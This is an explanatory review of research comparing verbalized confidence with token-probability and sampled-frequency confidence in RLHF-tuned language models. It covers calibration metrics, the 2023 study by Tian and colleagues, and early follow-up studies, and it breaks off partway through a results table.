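# Is verbalized confidence better calibrated than token probabilities in RLHF-tuned language models?

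## Two ways to read a model's confidence and how they are scored

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that should track how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Researchers can compute it from the probabilities the model uses while generating text, or they can ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes. The two numbers often differ for the same answer. Researchers began debating which to trust for chat models when *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the written number usually matched accuracy better. Later studies reached different conclusions, partly because "the model's probability" and "better calibrated" can each refer to several calculations.

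### Confidence from token probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Take the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", an example that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use throughout. Suppose a model answers "George Washington" in two tokens, with a probability of 0.70 for "George" and then, with "George" in place, 0.98 for "Washington". (These figures and the others for this question are invented.)

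Token confidence is any score computed from such probabilities. The most direct one is the product over the answer's T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

Here that is 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69. The x stands for all the text before the answer, including the question, any instructions and any worked examples. This text is the scoring context, and changing it can change the probability of the same answer.

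The product of token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so ten tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.60. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the common correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean per token, which is 0.83 in the example with unequal token probabilities. A third option is to use only the first token's probability, which is 0.70 in that example. One answer from one model can therefore have three token-based confidences, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

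A deeper problem is that token probabilities depend on wording. Suppose the model gives 0.69 to its full answer and 0.22 to just "Washington". Both make the same claim, so the claim's probability is about 0.91, higher than that of either wording. The main objection to token probabilities in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is that they measure uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, when a user wants uncertainty about the claim itself. One can sometimes add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but a complex claim has far too many.

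Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the difficulty of scoring answers that span several tokens. If the prompt lists (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, the model only has to answer with a letter, and for a single-token answer the product, the mean and the first-token score are equal. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated in this format but less so when they had to write out the chosen option in full.

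Researchers can use sampled frequency when token probabilities are unavailable. They ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Ten samples might yield "George Washington" six times, "Washington" three times and "John Adams" once. The confidence in "George Washington" is then 0.9 if answers are matched by meaning, or 0.6 if they must match exactly. Tian and colleagues took ten samples per question because many chat models were closed and did not expose per-token probabilities, and they used a language model to decide which answers meant the same. The estimate is coarse because ten samples can produce only multiples of 0.1, and the standard error is nearly 0.1 when the true probability is 0.9. Tian and colleagues also tried twenty samples with one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and found no meaningful improvement in its calibration.

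To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer as a proposed answer, asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of the "True" option. Because the model judges a single claim, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", don't compete for probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding worked examples improved it a good deal, and on short-answer tasks so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

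### Confidence in words

Verbalized confidence is the probability or likelihood phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. In the simplest prompt that Tian and colleagues used, the model has to give its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. If the model replies "George Washington" and "0.95", its confidence score is 0.95, regardless of the probability with which it generated the characters "0.95".

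The model can also choose a phrase from a fixed list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and the phrase must then be converted into a number. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people said what probability such phrases suggest to them. The other used the model's accuracy on held-out questions where it had chosen each phrase, so the resulting score benefits from labelled data.

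| Score | What the researcher reads | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, product | Probability of the whole answer string | 0.69 |
| Token confidence, length-normalized | Geometric mean per token | 0.83 |
| Token confidence, first token | Probability of "George" | 0.70 |
| Sampled frequency | Share of ten samples with the same meaning | 0.9 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" for the proposed answer | 0.92 |
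| Verbalized confidence | The number in the reply | 0.95 |

Any model that writes text can give a verbalized confidence, and it is the only score in the table that an ordinary user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this score is sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt. They also point out that it conflates whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty with whether it puts that information into words accurately.

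### Calibration and the metrics

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, out of 100 answers given a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Researchers can't assess calibration from a single answer, so they need a set of questions, a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether each answer was right.

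Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those are correct. In the first bin, accuracy is 0.75, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. In the second, accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A lower ECE is better, and zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

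If every one of those confidences were replaced with 0.71, the model's overall accuracy, all the answers would fall into one bin with a gap of zero, so the ECE would be zero. Yet the constant would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has perfect ECE. ECE also depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, 15 of them in their main results, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences in ECE between two papers may therefore mean very little.

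Unlike ECE, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 71 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, which make 2,059 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 14 = 630 pairs, and 1,039 pairs are ties, so AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56. For the constant confidence, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

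The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (confidence_i − correct_i)²

The Brier score, for which lower is also better, combines calibration with discrimination. In the example, the original confidence score has a Brier score of 0.218. The two calibration gaps contribute 0.0145 of this (0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05²). The remaining 0.2035 would still be there if the model had written 0.75 and 0.65, the correct accuracies for its two groups. The constant score gets 0.206, which is better than the original because it has no calibration gap, but slightly worse than the 0.2035 that the corrected values would get.

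Tian and colleagues also report a figure they label AUC, which is easy to mistake for AUROC. It is the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, where coverage is the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on that share. In the example, this selective AUC is about 0.74 for the original score and 0.71 for the constant. Its baseline is the model's accuracy, whereas AUROC's is always 0.5. A model that is right 90% of the time gets about 0.90 from a constant score, so selective AUC can rise simply because the answers got better.

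Researchers often use temperature scaling to correct a model's confidence before they compute the metrics. Guo and colleagues divide the model's raw outputs by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer to uniform. They fit T on labelled held-out data by minimizing the negative log likelihood. Scaling keeps the same top-ranked answer, so it doesn't change accuracy. On an image classifier with 100 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a single confidence p that an answer is right, the equivalent step replaces p with p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β), where β is 1/T. With β = 0.5, close to the best fit in the example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55.

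| Confidences on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.71 throughout | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 and 0.55, after scaling | 0.04 | 0.207 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

A score can therefore do better than another on one metric and worse on a different one without contradiction. If scaling with one fitted parameter removes most of a score's ECE, its raw ECE matters only to people who have no labelled data to fit that parameter.

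### Why researchers distrusted the probabilities of tuned models

A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training loss is the negative log likelihood, which only the true conditional distribution minimizes in expectation, so there is reason to hope that the model's probabilities are sensible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the model towards responses that people prefer. Typically, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and further training makes high-reward responses more probable. But if one answer earns even slightly more reward than the others, the model maximizes expected reward by giving that answer all the probability, however uncertain the matter is. Most chat products have been through RLHF or some other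 form of instruction tuning, the broader term for training a model to follow instructions.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked at the effect briefly in 2022. Most of their paper concerns base models of up to 52 billion parameters, whose letter-option probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, with calibration generally improving with size. In what they called a quick experiment, they also plotted calibration for RLHF versions of these models, and it looked very poor. Applying the same temperature of 2.5 on all three evaluations removed most of the miscalibration. So in this case RLHF had mainly made the probabilities too extreme, while largely preserving the information in them. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could undo.

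The best-known evidence on how RLHF affects calibration comes from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration before and after RLHF and showed that it was worse afterwards. Tian and colleagues cite this result as a motive for their own work. Few similar results have followed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

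*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), from the same spring, reported a less discouraging result for GPT-4. It measured the probability that models gave their chosen answers on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Where GPT-4's probability averaged 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that chat models' token probabilities are useless.

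Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could learn to state usable probabilities. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type, so the model learned to state low confidence on the types it usually got wrong. They then tested it on other arithmetic and compared the verbalized number with the length-normalized token probability of the answer and a fine-tuned version of P(True).

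The verbalized number scored best on problems with several correct answers and worst on multiplication and division problems with one correct answer. On the first set, its Brier score was 0.220, against 0.374 for token probability and 0.337 for the P(True) variant (lower is better). On the second set, the verbalized number scored 0.155, token probability 0.104 and the P(True) variant 0.117, while a constant confidence scored 0.153. The wording problem explains at least part of the first result. "Name any prime number below 208" has 46 correct answers, and a model that spreads its probability over them will give each one a low probability even if it can recognize them all as correct.

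However, GPT-3 was a base model and learned from thousands of labelled examples, though 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well. Nobody had yet compared the two kinds of score across the leading RLHF-tuned chat models by prompting alone.

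## The 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues

Tian and colleagues presented their comparison at the EMNLP conference in Singapore in December 2023. They report in the abstract that the verbalized confidences of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude are typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often cutting ECE by half. The experiment covered five models, three sets of questions and about ten ways of getting a confidence score. The claim holds up well for some combinations and fails for others.

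### Models, questions and grading

The five models, all trained with RLHF, were gpt-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and Llama-2-70B-Chat from Meta. Llama-2 was the only one with public weights, and the only one missing from the abstract.

All the questions have short factual answers. A thousand came from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote, and another thousand from SciQ, a set of science exam questions written by crowdworkers. The remaining 817 are all of TruthfulQA, whose designers chose questions that models are likely to answer with common misconceptions. One is about what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. The models received no supporting documents or answer options.

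Free-form answers are hard to grade. If the reference answer is "evaporation" and the model writes "the process of evaporation", an exact-match test will mark it wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether the reply was essentially equivalent to the reference.

This choice can affect the comparison as well as the accuracy figures. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the answers, measured accuracy falls by five points and every confidence score looks more overconfident than it is. This unfairly favors methods that tend to give lower scores. The risk is probably greatest on TruthfulQA, where a correct answer can take many forms.

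The number of questions also limits the precision of the results. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated, even though both were tested on the same questions.

### The prompts

With the plain one-stage prompt, the model must give a guess and its probability in a single reply, with no explanation. The prompt shows the required format but contains no solved questions, so the model gets no feedback on how often it is right.

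The researchers varied this prompt in several ways:

- **Several guesses.** The model lists two or four guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer, and its probability as the confidence.
- **Two stages.** The model first gives only its answer. A second message then asks for the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers ran this version with one, two and four guesses.
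- **Two stages with reasoning.** The model explains its thinking step by step (chain of thought) before it answers, and the explanation stays in view when the second message asks for a probability.
- **Likelihood phrases.** The model picks a phrase in place of a number, and the researchers convert it with either the survey values or held-out accuracy.

Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with two scores that should reflect the model's own probabilities. One was a version of P(True), which they estimated by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the replies. The other was their main baseline, listed in their tables as "Label prob."

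### What "Label prob." measures

"Label prob." is the share of ten sampled replies that give the most common answer. A figure in the paper contrasts verbalized confidence with gpt-3.5-turbo's "log probabilities", but the study had no access to that model's log probabilities. The experiment therefore never compared verbalized confidence with an answer's token probabilities, whether as a product, a mean or the first token's alone. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that anyone repeating the experiment on an open model has no original token score to copy.

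The researchers grouped replies by meaning, so this baseline avoids the wording problem that affects token scores. It is worse in other respects, and most of its defects make the model look more confident than it is.

One defect is a bias that comes from taking the largest share of a small sample. Suppose a model is torn between two answers and gives each of them half the time. Its true probability for either answer is 0.5. But ten samples will split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise one answer gets six, seven or more, and the method reports that answer's share. The average of the larger share is

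0.5 + (1/2) × C(10, 5) / 2^10 = 0.5 + 126/1024 ≈ 0.62

The reported confidence is thus 0.12 too high on average. With three answers at one third each, the largest share of ten averages 0.49, which is 0.16 too high. The bias nearly disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others. With answers at 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.71. The method therefore overstates confidence mainly on questions where the model's answers vary most, which is where a confidence score is most useful.

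McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found a related bias in practice. They studied semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, in five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Estimates from ten samples were lower on average than a reference estimate that used a hundred samples and the token probabilities. Small samples miss the rarer answers, so the model seems more certain than it is.

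To address concerns about sample size, Tian and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo with twenty samples and found no meaningful gain. Some later papers report similar results. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), models repeatedly judged which of two responses was better. For most models, agreement between runs had its lowest ECE at ten runs, with little to gain from more. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared five, ten and twenty samples and reports that the gains level off, although Brier scores still fell by up to about 0.02 between ten and twenty. That paper scores confidence against a model's capability on a question rather than the correctness of one answer. Its explanation is that more samples can't help when the most common answer is wrong, because the estimate settles on that answer's share of the samples.

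However, going from ten samples to twenty is a weak test for the bias. When the model is evenly split between two answers, doubling the sample lowers average confidence only from 0.62 to 0.59, and even a hundred samples leave it at 0.54. If one question in five were an even split, the bias would raise average confidence across the set by about 0.025 with ten samples. Doubling the sample would remove only 0.007 of that, too little to notice in a set of 1,000 questions. So the check rules out a large sampling problem, but it could easily have missed a bias of 0.02 or 0.03. A bias of that size could account for the small differences in the results below, but it is far too small to explain the large ones.

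The Claude models had a further handicap because the researchers sampled them with a top-p of 0.7. This setting keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches 0.7, and discards the rest. If the first token of one answer has a probability of 0.75 and the first token of its rival has 0.25, the rival can never appear. All ten samples then start with the same token, and an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.75 may get a frequency of 1.0. Claude's frequencies therefore describe a sharpened version of the model's distribution.

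The two methods also scored different answers. The frequency method scored the most common of ten answers, while the verbalized method scored the guess in a single reply. The most common answer is often somewhat more accurate than a single sample, which would improve the frequency method's selective AUC. The tables don't separate this effect from the quality of the confidence score.

A more basic objection is that how often a model gives an answer need not reflect its confidence in that answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model with 60% confidence in its best answer should give that answer every time if the aim is to be right as often as possible. On this view, Tian and colleagues' finding that the stated numbers were better calibrated is unsurprising, because the two scores describe different distributions.

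### Results for gpt-3.5-turbo

The study's fullest set of results is for gpt-3.5-turbo. The values below are raw ECE, before any temperature scaling.

| Confidence score for gpt-3.5-turbo | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency ("Label prob.") | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Number, one stage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
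| Number, one stage, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Number, one stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Number, two stages, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Number, two stages, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Number, two stages, with reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

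The plain one-stage number has a lower ECE than the sampled frequency on all three sets, but by very different margins. On TriviaQA its ECE is half as large. On SciQ the difference is 0.022, small enough that the sampling bias could explain it. On TruthfulQA the difference is larger, but both scores are off by about 40 percentage points or more, so neither would be much use.

Asking for the answer and the probability in separate turns can change calibration substantially. When gpt-3.5-turbo gave its answer first and its probability in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340, well above the 0.256 for sampled frequency. With this two-stage prompt and one guess, verbalized confidence narrowly beat sampled frequency on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA but clearly lost on SciQ. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the one-stage and two-stage prompts sometimes give drastically different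 calibration, but they do not establish why.

Asking the model to reason before answering slightly lowered the two-stage prompt's ECE on all three datasets, but it was still higher than the ECE of the one-stage numerical prompt. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting does not improve verbalized calibration, at least on questions like these, which mostly test factual recall.

Likelihood phrases did surprisingly well, with a lower ECE than the plain number on every set even when converted using the survey values, which require no labelled answers. Part of the reason may be that people take "Almost certain" to mean less than 100%, so the conversion caps the confidence of a model that would otherwise write 1.0. The method in the last row of the table looks better still, but it used labelled data, so a fair comparison would be with scores that did too. Across all their results,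 however, the researchers judge that numbers work as well as words or better.

### Where the "relative 50%" comes from

With the plain one-stage prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo's stated confidence has a lower ECE than its sampled answer frequency, by 51% on TriviaQA, 9% on SciQ and 14% on TruthfulQA. For GPT-4, the reductions are 69%, 8% and 21%. This prompt reaches the claimed 50% reduction only on TriviaQA.

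The prompt with four guesses does much better, with reductions of 47% to 75% across the two GPT models and the three sets. The abstract's figure therefore fairly describes what verbalized confidence can achieve with the right prompt, but it is a poor guide to what happens when someone simply asks a chat model how sure it is.

Tian and colleagues compare the effect of asking for several guesses to a finding in psychology that people judge more accurately when they consider the opposite of what they believe. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities of four different answers should add up to no more than 1, because normally only one can be right. A model that gives 0.9 to a lone guess may give the same guess 0.6 when it also has to assign probabilities to three others. If the model was overconfident, the lower number reduces ECE, even when the model is no better at telling its right answers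 from its wrong ones.

Selective AUC helps to separate these accounts because it depends on accuracy and the order of the confidences, but not on their level. For gpt-3.5-turbo, going from one guess to four raised it from 0.879 to 0.896 on TriviaQA and from 0.744 to 0.763 on SciQ, but lowered it from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA. For GPT-4, it rose on TriviaQA and fell on the other two sets. Three rises and three falls don't suggest a reliable gain in discrimination. Raw ECE fell much more consistently, in five of the six cases, so the extra guesses seem mostly to lower the confidences.

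More guesses do not always help either. On TriviaQA, gpt-3.5-turbo did slightly better with two guesses than with four. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on multiple-choice questions and found an ECE of 0.230 with two guesses and 0.233 with four. Multiple-choice questions already show the model the rival answers, which may be why listing more of them made little difference.

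The comparison also has a selection problem. Tian and colleagues tested about nine verbalized methods against one main baseline and reported them all on the same questions. Picking the best prompt after seeing the scores makes it look somewhat better calibrated than it is. The gap on SciQ, where asking for four guesses cut gpt-3.5-turbo's ECE from 0.256 to 0.065, is too large for selection to explain. But a user with a new model and no labelled data can't know beforehand which prompt will work best.

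### After temperature scaling

Tian and colleagues also report each result after temperature scaling. The table gives ECE before and after.

| Model and questions | Sampled frequency | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.068 → 0.076 | 0.054 → 0.057 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, SciQ | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.234 → 0.084 | 0.065 → 0.051 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, TruthfulQA | 0.451 → 0.317 | 0.389 → 0.256 | 0.203 → 0.189 |
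| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.024 → 0.038 | 0.041 → 0.039 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.201 → 0.084 | 0.056 → 0.059 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 → 0.334 | 0.350 → 0.156 | 0.198 → 0.144 |

(Scaling can raise ECE slightly, as it does for the plain number on TriviaQA, because the fit minimizes negative log likelihood and not ECE.)

Temperature scaling removes most of the advantage of the four-guess prompt over the plain one. On SciQ with gpt-3.5-turbo, the difference between them shrinks from 0.169 to 0.033. This fits the idea that the extra guesses mainly lower the stated confidence, since a temperature fitted to labelled answers does the same. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions therefore gains much less from the four-guess prompt than someone with none.

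On SciQ, however, scaling widens the plain number's lead over the sampled frequency, from 0.022 to 0.096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. At first sight this is the study's strongest evidence for verbalized confidence, because it suggests that the frequencies have a flaw that no rescaling can fix.

But some of that fault comes from using only ten samples. If all ten agree, the confidence is 1, and temperature scaling cannot change it. A temperature of 2 would lower a stated probability of 0.95 to 0.81 and a true token probability of 0.97 to 0.85. All ten samples often agree even when the model's probability of giving that answer is well below 1. A model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

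If 60 of 100 questions each get ten matching answers, and 45 of those 60 are correct, the 60 questions have a confidence of 1 but an accuracy of 0.75. They contribute 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to ECE before and after scaling. Unless the analysis first lowers their confidence appreciably below 1, the temperature can only adjust the other 40.

The published values suggest that this happened. The sampled version of P(True) also produces many scores of exactly 1, and scaling hardly changed its ECE for gpt-3.5-turbo, which went from 0.312 to 0.309 on SciQ and from 0.470 to 0.471 on TruthfulQA. A high enough temperature moves every confidence strictly between 0 and 1 towards 0.5, and a constant 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so a fitted score should not end up much worse than that. On TruthfulQA, the scaled frequency had a Brier score of 0.345 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.362 for GPT-4, so many confident wrong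 answers must have kept their original scores.

The same problem can arise when a model states a confidence of 1.0. The plain verbalized number from gpt-3.5-turbo had a scaled Brier score of 0.322 on TruthfulQA, which is also worse than a constant 0.5 would get. GPT-4's score was 0.227. But scaling can correct a stated 0.95, and it could have corrected per-token probabilities, whereas it cannot correct a count of ten out of ten. The scaled comparison is therefore weak evidence of how verbalized confidence would compare with properly scaled token confidence.

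On the other two sets, the scaled Brier scores are much closer than the ECE values, which verbalized confidence often halves. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the plain number did better than the frequency on both TriviaQA (0.138 against 0.142) and SciQ (0.214 against 0.223). For GPT-4, the frequency did better on TriviaQA (0.077 against 0.084) but worse on SciQ (0.186 against 0.165).

### Claude, Llama-2 and the overall count

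Tian and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions, which gives fifteen comparisons between the sampled frequency and the plain one-stage number. They don't report how many comparisons each method wins, but the wins can be counted from the paper's tables.

| Wins for the plain one-stage number | Raw ECE | Scaled Brier score | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 (6 comparisons) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
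| Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat (9 comparisons) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The result depends heavily on the metric. Twelve wins out of fifteen on raw ECE is a good record. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, twelve or more wins would occur less than 2% of the time, though the comparisons aren't really independent, because all the models answered the same questions. By the same calculation, ten or more wins would occur 15% of the time, and eight is about what chance would give. So the plain number usually comes closer to the right level of confidence, but on this evidence it isn't clearly better for choosing which answers to trust.

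The result also depends on the model. On raw ECE, the plain verbalized number does worse than token probabilities in three comparisons, none of which involve GPT models. On the three non-GPT models, it does better in five of nine comparisons on the scaled Brier score and four of nine on selective AUC, which is close to an even split.

The finding mostly reverses for Claude 1. Its sampled frequencies were about as well calibrated as those of gpt-3.5-turbo or better, but it was much worse at stating its confidence in numbers. The frequencies did better than its stated confidence in most of the comparisons, even though the top-p setting cut off the less likely answers, which should have hurt the frequencies of an overconfident model.

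Claude 2, from the same company, behaved more like the GPT models. The researchers found that its frequencies were weaker than Claude 1's, while its verbalized confidence was about as good as gpt-3.5-turbo's overall and better than either GPT model's on TruthfulQA. The top-p setting has the opposite implication here, because some of the weakness of the frequencies could come from the sampling. Both Claude models had gone through RLHF, but only Claude 2 could state useful confidence numbers, so RLHF does not automatically produce good verbalized confidence.

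For Llama-2-70B-Chat, verbalized confidence improved on the frequencies by some metrics, most clearly on TruthfulQA, but the researchers describe the improvement as much less consistent than for the closed models. Llama-2 is the only one of the five models with downloadable weights, so it is the only one outsiders can still examine in full. Its results support the 2023 claim less than those of either GPT model.

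Tian and colleagues also used Llama-2 to check the premise of their study, that RLHF damages a model's own probabilities. They compared the 70-billion-parameter base model with the chat version on the same three sets of questions. The chat model was generally worse on both ECE and selective AUC, in line with what OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. This evidence is useful because both versions are public and anyone can repeat the comparison. But Meta had fine-tuned the chat model on example conversations before applying RLHF, so the damage could have come from either step or both.

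### Limits that the researchers state

Tian and colleagues note that their questions mostly test recall of facts. They leave open whether the result would hold for arithmetic or problems that take several steps of reasoning. This matters especially for their finding about chain of thought, since written reasoning adds little when the answer depends on whether the model has learned a fact.

They also say that the lack of technical detail about closed models limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. They could see that GPT-4 stated better probabilities than Claude 1, but not which part of its training was responsible. Owners can also withdraw closed models. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613. After that, researchers will be unable to sample those versions to test the baseline with more than ten answers per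 question.

Their last stated limitation is that the study covers only short answers. A paragraph can contain one true claim and one false one, and a single probability for the whole paragraph wouldn't show how likely each claim is to be true. They suggest it might be possible to break a long text into short questions and ask for a confidence on each, but they did not test this.

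## First follow-up studies on factual questions, 2023 to 2024

Between June 2023 and November 2024, five groups of researchers published work that bears on the finding of Tian and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to o1-preview, so the results below don't describe current models. They still show how the comparison between verbalized confidence and token probabilities depends on the questions, the score computed from those probabilities, and the metric.

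### Stated numbers that bunch near the top

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B (fine-tuned from Meta's first LLaMA) to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100%. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, dates, counting, common sense, law and business ethics, so they mostly tested reasoning, whereas Tian and colleagues had mainly tested recall.

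The models' stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, even for models that were often wrong. With the plain prompt, average ECE was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.377 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.180 for GPT-4. AUROC was 0.513, 0.551 and 0.627, so only GPT-4's confidences were noticeably better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying the way people talk about confidence in the training text.

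A prompt can lower ECE without changing the model's habit of stating high confidence. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, gpt-3.5-turbo got 28% right when it had to answer without explanation. Its ECE of 0.66 implies an average confidence of about 94%. When the prompt let it reason first, accuracy rose to 80% and ECE fell to 0.10, which implies that confidence was still about 90%. The improvement in ECE came mostly from higher accuracy, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. With reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064 but its confidence gave no help in finding the mistakes.

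The same bunching appears on multiple-choice questions. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on twelve question sets, including TruthfulQA, medical questions and eight subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all twelve sets and gave 0.9 for half of its answers. Raising the temperature, or telling the model it was fine to be less sure, made the confidence values more varied but the answers less accurate. Xiong and colleagues found that personas didn't help either. The ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo was 0.274 when told it was "a confident GPT" and 0.281 when told it was a cautious one.

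Shrivastava and colleagues tried 24 prompts and found little difference in selective AUC, which isn't affected by the overall level of the confidences. Their result therefore may not contradict the large effect of prompts in the 2023 experiment. The kinds of prompt they list also don't include asking for several guesses, which had produced the largest reductions in ECE for Tian and colleagues.

### Verbalized confidence against repeated answers

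Xiong and colleagues also measured sampled frequency for gpt-3.5-turbo. They sampled five answers per question, half as many as in the 2023 baseline, at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives ECE for sampled frequency and two kinds of verbalized confidence.

| Confidence score for gpt-3.5-turbo | Maths | Dates | Common sense (StrategyQA) | Law | Business ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency, five answers | 0.063 | 0.170 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.207 |
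| Number after reasoning | 0.101 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.397 | 0.300 |
| Number with several guesses | 0.196 or 0.398 | 0.261 or 0.401 | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.124 |

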